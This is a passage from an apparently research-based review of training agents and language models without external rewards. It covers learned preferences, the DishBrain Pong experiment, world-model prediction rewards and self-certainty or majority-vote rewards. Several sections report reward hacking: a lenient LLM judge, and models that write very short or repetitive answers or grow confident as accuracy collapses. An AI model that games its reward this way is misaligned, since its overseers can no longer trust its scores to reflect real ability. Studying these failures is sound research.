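If preferences are predictions, an agent might learn them from experience like any other prediction. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. They trained a world model, froze its weights and started the agent with equal preferences for everything. After each episode, the agent increased its preferences for the things it had encountered, in proportion to how often it had encountered them. It then planned the next episode by minimising expected free energy with the new preferences.

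This turns habits into goals. Suppose the agent in the house starts with a count of 1 for each of the 19 views and adds 1 to a view's count each time it sees that view. Ten visits to the cupboard raise the preferred probability of that view from 5% to 38%, which gives the agent a reason to go back.

In a version of FrozenLake with no reward, agents that learned preferences over states kept to a small part of the map when the map stayed the same. They explored most when it changed every 20 steps, because they kept meeting states they hadn't seen before. When it changed at every step, they stopped exploring and developed something like a habit, going directly to one of two favoured locations whatever the map looked like.

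Sajid and colleagues also built a three-dimensional room with red and green floor tiles and grey walls. The agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall often stayed there. The walls were common and the world model predicted them well, so preferences for them built up quickly. Nobody had chosen this goal, and an agent with a different early history might have learned another.

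These agents learned from real observations, but how often an agent observes something is poor evidence of whether it is worth pursuing. A prior can work as a goal only if something prevents the agent's observations from overwriting it. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that by leaving out a reward "we forego control over the agent's behaviour", and advise against using the method for self-driving cars.

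Designers can avoid this by filling in the record themselves. Berseth and colleagues started SMiRL's record with pictures of the Tetris boards they wanted, a box shape in one test and a checkerboard in another, and the agent arranged its pieces to match. This method needed no recorded actions or score, but somebody again had to choose the pictures.

### Neurons playing Pong

The best-known attempt to test the free-energy principle on living cells is DishBrain. In *In Vitro Neurons Learn and Exhibit Sentience When Embodied in a Simulated Game-World*, Kagan and colleagues (2022) grew human and mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of Pong. Electrical pulses signalled the ball's position to the culture, and activity in certain regions moved the paddle. The culture received a brief, regular stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of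 irregular stimulation when it missed. The experiment used no food, dopamine or other conventional reward.

If neurons act to make their input predictable, they should learn to hit the ball. Kagan and colleagues reported that rallies grew longer within five minutes of play, and that this depended on feedback about the results of the culture's own activity. Friston co-wrote the paper, which presents the improvement as support for the free-energy principle.

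Critics objected most strongly to the word "sentience". Balci and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Claims of Emergent Intelligence and Sentience in a Dish*, argued that the results didn't justify it. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. This is much weaker than the ability to feel, which is what most readers of their paper's title would have taken the word to mean.

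It is unclear whether predictability caused the learning, because the two kinds of feedback also differed in length and strength. The cultures may have responded to the amount of stimulation as well as its irregularity. A stronger test would match the two stimuli in everything except their predictability. Even if that test gave the same result, the cells' only goal of playing Pong would be the one the experimenters created by following each miss with noise. If noise followed hits instead, the culture should learn to miss through the same tendency.

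## Can predicting the results of its own actions replace rewards and demonstrations?

Curiosity rewards an agent for choosing actions whose results are hard to predict, and surprise avoidance rewards it for choosing actions whose results are easy to predict. An agent can also learn to predict results without being rewarded for which actions it chooses, and then use what it learned on tasks people give it. Researchers have tested this mainly on language models, which read each observation and write each action as text.

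### Trying what the expert didn't do

In early experience, the method described in the first section, Zhang and colleagues add to an expert's records by trying other actions and recording the results. In ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent moves objects around a house, they took 21,031 expert steps and tried eight other valid actions at each, picked at random. Together with the expert's own actions, this gave 189,279 examples. In other environments, the model proposed at least some of the alternatives itself.

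The simpler use of these examples is implicit world modelling. The model first trains on them to predict observations, using the formula from the first section, and then trains on the expert's actions in the ordinary way. The world model is implicit because it has no separate weights and the finished agent doesn't simulate anything before it acts.

Self-reflection turns the same trials into explanations. The model sees the expert's action, a few alternatives and the result of each, and writes a passage $c_i^j$ on why the expert's action was better. It then trains to produce the passage and the expert's action $a_i$ from the observation $o_i$ alone. With $j$ numbering the alternatives, it maximises

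$$\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid o_i)$$

For example, if the expert bought a \$15 shirt on a \$20 budget, the reason given in the passage might be that a \$30 shirt would have exceeded the budget. That reason also applies to purchases the expert never made.

Both uses need an environment where mistakes do little harm. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one of the alternative actions was to press "Buy Now" on a pair of headphones before choosing the colour. The model learned from this what the confirmation page looks like. On a real website, the same action would have placed a real order.

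The table gives the results for the smallest of the three models tested, which has three billion parameters. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, except for question answering, where they measure overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Imitation | With implicit world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 78.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 51.6 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
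| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 19.4 | 28.3 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 21.3 | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 24.3 | 26.1 | 28.7 |
| SearchQA (question answering) | 38.0 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 41.8 | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 6.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

Both methods also improved the two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, in every environment. World modelling helped most in WebShop, where a given click usually has the same effect. Self-reflection helped most in TravelPlanner, where the agent must satisfy many constraints at once. In unfamiliar ALFWorld settings, world modelling raised the largest model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, a bigger gain than in familiar settings.

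Early experience also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. On WebShop, the largest model did better with early experience and an eighth of the demonstrations than with imitation of the full set. In ALFWorld, half the demonstrations were enough. The method requires less expert work but many more interactions with the environment.

Seeing the results seems to be essential for self-reflection. The model's WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0% when it explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results, but rose to 58.2% when it saw them. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the expert's action to each alternative, with no observations to predict. The score reached 53.1% before training broke down, so part of the gain may come from contrasting good actions with worse ones. World modelling improved steadily as the model tried more alternatives,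 but self-reflection worked best with two to four. With a longer list, some of the alternatives would also have led to success, and the model had to explain why they were worse.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the smallest model on task reward in WebShop. Its success rate reached 82.0% after earlier training by imitation, 89.8% after self-reflection and 92.2% after world modelling. Without any of this earlier training, the model started with a success rate of zero, so it had little reward to learn from, and it reached only 3.9%.

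### Rewarding accurate predictions

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, dropped the expert altogether. Their model attempts each training task several times, and the system records every action and the observation that followed. The model then goes back over these records. Given the history and the action, it reasons in writing and predicts the next observation $\hat o_{t+1}$. Its reward is

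$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat o_{t+1}),\, E(o_{t+1})\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$E$ is an embedding model, a separate network that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. In ALFWorld the threshold $\tau$ was 0.2, so a prediction could use different words from the real observation and still receive the reward. GRPO then makes the rewarded predictions more likely.

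This signal comes from checking the model's predictions against what actually happened, and it avoids the dark-room problem from the previous section. The model predicts the results of actions that have already been recorded, so it can't improve its score by choosing actions with predictable results.

Yu and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives on ALFWorld and τ²-Bench, using the same starting models. In τ²-Bench, the agent helps a simulated customer by chatting and using software tools. The figures are average percentages of tasks completed.

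| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the exact next observation | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Reward for predicting the next observation | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Imitation | 82.5 | 43.7 |
| Imitation with implicit world modelling | 83.1 | 43.3 |
| Imitation with self-reflection | 83.3 | 45.0 |
| Exact fine-tuning, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
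| Prediction reward, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

In ALFWorld, rewarding the agent for correctly predicting the results of its actions more than doubled its success rate, but task reward and imitation each did far better. Prediction training was more useful as preparation, and adding task reward afterwards gave the best result in the column.

On τ²-Bench, the prediction reward did as well as task reward, but the comparison depends on the set-up. The benchmark has only 178 training tasks, which give task reward little training signal, whereas a single conversation supplies many observations to predict. The prediction reward also needed some tailoring. Embeddings can miss a wrong field in a tool's output, so Yu and colleagues scored predicted outputs by how much wording they shared with the real ones. With embeddings alone, the result was 34.7%.

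Under the benchmark's official settings, where GPT-4.1 plays the customer and conversations can be longer, the agent trained on the prediction reward scored 45.3%, compared with 38.0% for the agent trained on task reward. Part of that lead may come from the training data, because half the conversations used for prediction had GPT-4.1 as the customer, while the task-reward agent had practised only with a different model.

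Fine-tuning on the exact next observation made the agent worse at both benchmarks, even though implicit world modelling uses the same objective. The objective treats every word as equally important, including object numbers that the model has no way of knowing. Yu and colleagues found that this training changed far more of the network's weights than the prediction reward did. After ALFWorld training, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 10 points, compared with 2 for the prediction reward. Early experience follows the fine-tuning with imitation, which teaches the model to act again, but this can fail when there are very few demonstrations. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a small model given only 32 demonstrations completed 12.0% of ALFWorld tasks after imitation alone and 3.1% when implicit world modelling came first.

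The choice of judge also mattered. When a large language model scored each prediction between 0 and 1, replacing the embedding reward, ALFWorld success fell to 3.6%. The judge sometimes gave high scores to predictions that showed no real grasp of what the action would do. This is reward hacking, and it happened because the judge compared predictions with the real observations too leniently.

### Do the predictions have to be right?

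The obvious explanation for the 32.6% is that the model learned how its environment works. Blinded human annotators judged that 67% of its ALFWorld predictions included everything critical to the task, up from 11% before training. In a control, Yu and colleagues rewarded the model only for writing its prediction in the right format. That agent reached 15.1%, so practice with the records and the format could not explain the gain.

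Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more severely in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained copies of the same starting model with the same kind of reward, but varied what each was rewarded for. One was rewarded for predicting the true next observation. Another was rewarded for matching a real observation from a different point in the records, which was usually the wrong answer. For a third, a coin flip decided each reward.

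| ALFWorld agent | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The coin flips produced nearly three quarters of the improvement in single attempts. These figures come from tests in which the game listed the valid actions at each step. When the agents had to write valid actions without that list, the one trained on true observations completed 9.0% of tasks, while the other two trained agents completed more than 14%.

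The trained agents weighed alternative actions more often than the untrained one, and the share of steps spent going in circles fell from 25% to about 3% or less. It is less clear why random rewards would have this effect, since they favour no response on average. One possible cause is a small bonus for varied output, which was part of the training in all three cases.

This result may be compatible with the format control, although the two seem to conflict. A model soon learns to use the right format every time, and GRPO provides no learning signal when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. Training on format alone therefore probably stalled early, while coin flips kept producing unequal rewards and so kept changing the weights. If so, the format control rules out exposure to the data alone as the explanation, but not side effects of continued training.

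Yu and colleagues could reply that Che and colleagues' model learned too little to affect its performance. Its accuracy rose by only 11 points, and coin flips alone raised accuracy by 7. In ScienceWorld, however, training on true observations almost doubled accuracy, from 36.7% to 71.7%, yet the agent still completed under 2% of tasks in a single attempt. This result counts against the reply but isn't decisive, because a model that weak may be unable to use what it learned.

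Correct predictions still helped somewhat. In ALFWorld with listed actions, the agent trained on true observations succeeded most often in a single attempt. When Che and colleagues shuffled its rewards among the predictions in each group, its success rate dropped from 37.3% to 28.4%. Without a control like this, a rise in task success after prediction training is weak evidence that better predictions caused it.

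### Where the goal came from

Neither method's prediction formula includes a preference for finishing the task. A model scores the same for correctly predicting that a knife will land in the bin as for correctly predicting that it will land on the side table.

In early experience, the goal comes from the expert. Implicit world modelling ends with imitation of the expert, and in self-reflection the model has to justify whatever the expert did, including any mistakes. In some environments, task success also helped determine which demonstrations the agent copied, although the agent never trained on the scores directly. For Tau-Bench, a language model generated the expert records, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that earned the full task reward. For SearchQA, they kept only those that ended in the right answer.

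Yu and colleagues' agent had no expert to copy, but its prompt told it what to do, for example to put a knife on a side table. The starting model's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, and it completed 13.0% of the tasks before any prediction training. After that training, the main change was that it made fewer mistakes, which helps with any instruction, including a harmful one. In ALFWorld, the share of invalid or unproductive actions fell from 59% to 39%, and in τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 25% to 9%.

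Suppose the four places in the house lie behind unmarked doors, and somebody tells the agent to go to the kitchen. If the agent follows instructions but doesn't know where each door leads, it has a one in four chance of choosing the right door on its first attempt. Once it has learned to predict what lies behind each door, it will choose correctly every time. If nobody tells it where to go and it has no other goal, it will choose doors at random even with this knowledge.

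The results therefore depend heavily on the starting model. In τ²-Bench, the prediction reward helped the two stronger starting models considerably, but the weaker Qwen2.5-7B had trouble using what it had learned to make better decisions. A network that had never learned to follow instructions would presumably only get better at predicting. Prediction can replace some of the demonstrations and rewards used in the last stage of training, but the agent still depends on the earlier ones that taught it to follow instructions.

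### Which parts of a prediction matter?

Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to put a knife on a side table. The model predicted that the countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. It actually held butter knives, spoons, forks, bottles and several other things, but no knife of the kind the task required. The prediction could easily score well on an overall measure of similarity, although it was wrong about the one object the agent needed.

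The amount of text that changes is no better a guide. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* that opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug produces one short line that may be essential to the task.

One response is to predict only what an action changes, because a click may alter just a few words on a web page of thousands. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes systems that do this. The approach concentrates training on the action's effects, but predicted changes become unreliable faster than predicted full pages when an agent plans many steps ahead. *MemWM* (2026) instead changes how predictions are tested, comparing the predicted and real states fact by fact because a fluent description can include objects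 that aren't there.

These approaches still don't determine which changes or facts matter. That depends on a decision, and so on some source of goals. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, use an expert's next action. They train a separate simulator of WebShop, and a fixed reference model reads both the real page and the simulated one. The simulator's reward is

$$R = -\big|\,\bar\ell(a^* \mid \hat o) - \bar\ell(a^* \mid o)\,\big|$$

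where $a^*$ is the action that the expert took next and $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives it. If the simulated page leaves out the product the expert clicked on, the probability per token might fall from 90% to 9%, giving a reward of about −2.3. If the page leaves out a product nobody wanted, the probability hardly changes and the reward stays near zero. The simulator also loses reward if it makes the right action too obvious.

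Huang and colleagues checked their measure by deleting content from pages. On a standard measure of word overlap, pages missing some irrelevant content scored 0.80, while pages missing the crucial product scored 0.96, so the useless pages scored higher. On their own measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.76 and 0.10 respectively.

The practical gains were smaller. The language model Qwen3-8B completed 29 of 200 shopping tasks on the real version of WebShop. When it chose its actions in the simulator and the researchers replayed them in the real version, it succeeded on 10 of those 29 tasks with the original simulator and 14 with the retrained one. With other reference models, the number was 10 or 11. The measure only captures details that affect the reference model's output. If delivery charges didn't affect that output, the simulator could get them wrong without changing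 the measure.

Cai and colleagues train an agent on what it is uncertain about. Before acting, the agent writes three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. The system searches past records for evidence, and a larger language model uses it to write a passage that corrects the beliefs and answers the questions. The agent trains on that passage instead of the next observation. After this training, followed by a little imitation and then task reward, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 83.1% of ALFWorld tasks. The figure was 76.8% when the first stage was ordinary next-observation prediction and 74.0% when that stage was skipped. Some of the advantage may have come from the larger model, which wrote the passages for ALFWorld, while next-observation prediction used the game's raw text.

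Other methods train on prediction and task reward at the same time, by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{prediction}}$$

with $\lambda$ setting the weight of prediction. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, use the agent's uncertainty about its action to choose which observations to train on. *Model What Matters* (2026) looks at what the agent wrote after seeing an observation, and uses this to choose which parts of the observation it should have predicted.

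Gao and colleagues use the task reward to judge which predictions are relevant. They train their agent with PPO, which includes a critic, a network that estimates the chance of eventual success from a given situation. At each step the policy proposes several actions, a world model predicts what would follow each one, and the critic estimates the chance of success from there. The policy then learns to favour the actions with the highest estimates. After training, the agent acts without the world model or the critic.

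They first checked whether such estimates were good enough to use. With a partly trained agent, taking the most popular of four proposed actions completed 56.9% of ALFWorld tasks. Letting the critic choose an action using predicted results raised this to 66.4%, and using real results raised it to 70.4%. The critic was often wrong when two actions looked about equally good, so the full method gives more weight to larger differences between estimates, based on how well similar differences matched real outcomes earlier in training. With about the same number of real steps as PPO alone, the full method raised success from 63.5% to 87.5% in ALFWorld and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld.

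The world model almost always predicted an observation exactly when it followed from what the agent had already seen, but did so only 26% of the time when an action revealed new objects. Many of these errors are harmless. In the house, no world model can predict which picture the screen will show next, but a critic trained on the kitchen's reward would learn to assign all eight pictures the same value, so a wrong guess would not change where the agent goes.

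## Can a language model improve by rewarding its own confidence?

An agent using a web page or playing a game can see what its action did, but a model answering a mathematics question can find out whether it was right only if somebody supplies the answer or a way to check it. Reference answers are expensive, and nobody has them for the hardest questions. Researchers have therefore trained language models on rewards calculated from the models' own outputs, hoping that a model is more often right when it is confident or when several of its attempts agree.

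### Rewards for confidence and for agreement

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for self-certainty. At each position in an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

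$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is what the model has written so far, and $U$ gives every token the same probability. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% would give a reward of 0, 90% and 10% would give 0.51, and 99% and 1% would give 1.61. The reward has no upper limit, so the model can always increase it by becoming more certain.

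Other methods reward low entropy, using the average of $-H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}))$, where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Others reward the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, or the probability of the whole answer.

Test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards agreement with the majority vote described in the first section. It is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers. In the main experiments, the vote used 64 of the model's answers to each question, and the model trained on 32 of them. Both methods use GRPO as usual, with the new reward in place of a score for correctness.

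### Early results

Zhao and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and programming. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 23.6 | 9.3 |
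| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 34.1 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 29.9 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 41.6 | 15.3 |

In mathematics, training with either self-checked reward scored within a few points of training on correct answers. Self-certainty did better in programming, which was not part of this training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reward scoring the whole answer, not only its final result.

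Zuo and colleagues reported even larger gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Not all of the improvement is new mathematical knowledge. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on school mathematics before training on self-certainty, when it tended to write repetitive text, and 71.1% afterwards. A model could hardly learn arithmetic from its own confidence, so it probably had most of the ability already and learned to write usable answers.

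### Why the favourite answer takes over

Suppose somebody asks a language model which of the eight pictures lies on the workbench in the house. The model has never seen the workbench, but it names picture 3 in 40% of its answers and each of the others less often. Majority voting will reward the answers that name picture 3.

He and colleagues work out what happens next. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the policy $\pi_k$ that the model had before the update:

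$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best on this objective is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so the majority answer gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ on all the others. If $p_k$ is its probability before the update, then

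$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1 - p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1 - p_k}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each full update multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.72. Over three updates, the odds of picture 3 rise from 0.67 to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4, which takes its probability from 40% to 64%, 83% and 93%. The calculation is the same whether or not picture 3 is on the workbench, whereas an agent whose signal is checked against the world could find out by looking once.

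This process, called sharpening, concentrates the model's probability on the answer it already favoured. He and colleagues show that the confidence rewards also tend to do this. Real training takes one gradient step at a time, so each update moves the probability only part of the way to the value in the formula. The probability still approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and updates keep making it more likely.

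The repeated multiplication also depends on measuring each penalty from the latest policy. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, picture 3 would stop at 64%. Even so, measuring from the original model would give little protection at the penalty strengths people use. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005, which would let the odds grow by a factor of $e^{200}$ with a reward of 0 or 1.

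When two answers start out nearly level, the majority can change hands early in training. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often the runner-up wins. In the simplest case, where training on one answer doesn't affect the scores of the others, the probability is approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) = P\!\left(Y > \frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

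Here $Y$ is a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution, $\Delta$ is the initial gap between the two answers in log-odds, $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes. If the fraction equals one half, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. Quartering the step size doubles the fraction and lowers the runner-up's chance to 16%. In a real network the answers share weights, so reducing support for a third answer can also reduce support for one of the two leading answers.

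Hwang and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions and found that each model soon settled on one answer to each question, often a wrong one if the question was hard. They continued training after the answers to 1,792 questions had settled, and none of those answers changed.

Taking more samples makes the majority vote depend less on chance, but it doesn't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that detecting this bias generally requires outside supervision. Their method therefore addresses only the effect of chance, by making smaller updates to the model when a few different samples could have changed the result.

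### Gains that don't last

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems to see how long the improvement would continue. At first, rewarding the majority answer matched or beat rewarding correct answers on three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. They found the same rise and fall with all five self-checked rewards. Changing the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty or the number of answers per question mostly affected when the decline began. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

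The rewards failed in different ways. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it tends to be higher for short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, but for a hundred such tokens it is 0.003%. The model trained on this reward learned to write answers that were too short to be useful. When the reward is an average over tokens, a model can raise it by adding text that is easy to predict. Ten tokens with a probability of 50% each have an average log-probability of −0.69, but adding 90 repeated tokens at 99% raises the average to −0.08. Models trained on the two entropy-based rewards filled their answers with repetition. Those trained with self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly.

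He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding average log-probability. The model's default answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the two runs that corrected the answer, the sampled answers that earned the most reward were usually right. In the other 22 runs, the model became more certain of its original answer.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy peaked even earlier with three confidence rewards. It generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved only a little. Words such as "but" and "wait" also became rarer. A model tends to be uncertain at the points where it might change direction, so a reward for certainty discourages it from reconsidering.

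Models that developers had already trained to follow instructions gained little or got worse. He and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families collapsed later than the base models, or not at all during the test. These findings can both be true because a base model can have more to gain from tidier answers and still be less able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. There are also exceptions, such as the specialised model Qwen2.5-Math, which kept improving throughout in *No Free Lunch*.

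He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a quick test of a model. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. Measuring collapse requires the correct answers, though they describe the test as needing none, because they define collapse as the step at which less than 1% of rewards match those for correctness.

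### How wrong votes can still help

If training only strengthens existing preferences, it should do harm when those preferences are wrong. He et al. tested this with 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, but the model had improved on two competition tests. They also trained it on six problems, one at a time, where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. They argue that sharpening carries over to other problems, and helps on those where the model's confident answers tend to be correct.

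Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a more detailed explanation for training on many problems at once. Each update adds up the changes computed from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to one set of weights. They estimate that less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to a problem comes from that problem itself. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem, and wrong votes do serious damage only if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

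Suppose 256 problems each contribute a push of size 1. The total has a size of about $\sqrt{256} = 16$ if the directions are unrelated, and 256 if they are all the same. Wilson and colleagues found that the pushes from correct answers partly align, while the errors from majority voting are about as unrelated as those from random rewards, so the errors mostly cancel in a large batch.

They confirmed that agreement between errors matters more than their number by corrupting the correct rewards. If each reward flips between 0 and 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is

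$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\, G$$

where $G$ is the update from the correct rewards. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the update shrinks but keeps its direction. In the experiment, flipping 20% of rewards at random left the estimated direction intact, with a cosine of about 1 to the correct one. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, reduced the cosine to 0.29. At 31% it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

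This helps explain how a model trained on its own majority answers can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On 134 hard test problems, the original model's majority answer was wrong in 66 cases. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the trained model's majority answer was right in 13 of those cases, about three times as many as new samples from the original model would correct by chance. Using correct answers in training still improved accuracy more. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training, and to 84.5% when training used correct answers instead.

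Cancellation can't explain the gain in He and colleagues' single-problem runs, because there were no other problems to offset the error. General habits, such as finishing with a clearly marked answer, probably account for part of that gain.

### Why more problems can make things worse

He and colleagues found that training for 600 steps stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more, although more data usually makes training safer. A run on the 40 problems of a competition test was also stable, so test-time training is a relatively safe use of these rewards. Training on the small sets also changed the model less overall. This may be partly because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing more from a problem once all its answers to that problem agree, which can happen quickly with only 32 problems.

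Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that collapse comes from coupling between problems. In Ding's model there are $N$ questions with two possible answers, say yes and no, and the model's leaning on question $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The number $u_i$ affects only question $i$. The number $v$ moves every answer in the same direction, like a general bias towards "yes", and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, while every question contributes to the signal for $v$.

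If $v$ drifts towards "yes" by chance, a few more votes come out as "yes", and rewarding those votes strengthens the drift. With three votes per question, this feedback operates while the model gives its preferred answer a probability below 79%. Above that, questions resist the common push. The outcome is therefore a race. With more questions, the model takes longer to make up its mind about each one, which gives the shared bias more time to grow. Collapse sets in at about

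$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

questions, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance bias and $G$ is larger the less confident the model is at the start. In one simulation the threshold was 536. Above it, every question ended up with the same answer, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the model's reward rose to almost 1. Other couplings and starting levels of confidence moved the threshold to anywhere from 60 to 8,740.

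Ding also trained a small neural network to say which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A version designed so that any shared bias cancelled out never collapsed, and adding a shared bias brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory predicted individual cases poorly. Its best predictions were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. Rewarding the network for using both answers equally stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but another shared pattern took over and accuracy still fell to chance.

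*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) provides some evidence from a pretrained language model, a kind of model Ding did not test. Its experiment rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for agreeing with itself on 64 questions, each with ten lettered options, and the model mostly settled on the same letter for different questions.

These results are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues, who followed training for only 20 steps. Errors mostly cancelled over that period, but they still accumulated slightly faster than chance would predict. How to choose training data is less clear. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied problems because repeating the same ones could let errors build up, yet training on the small sets used by He and colleagues remained stable through hundreds of repetitions. An experiment that varied the number of problems and the number of repetitions separately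 could settle this.

### Using confidence more selectively

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps self-certainty as the signal but changes how training uses it. In one Intuitor run, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80 while accuracy fell from 73% to zero. In another example, a model repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of a number but left out 142, although it had already worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142. Its self-certainty was higher than before the decline in accuracy.

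An answer's average certainty can be high even if some passages are uncertain. A method called SIF therefore ranks the tokens of each answer by certainty and takes averages at ten levels of the ranking, from the most certain tokens to the least. An answer beats another if it scores higher at eight or more of the ten levels, and it earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the answers it is compared with. Training ignores short answers and questions on which all the remaining answers earn the same reward.

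The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests. SIF was measured at the end of training, while every other trained model was measured at the point where it scored best on a validation set, which gave those models an advantage.

| Training reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
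| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

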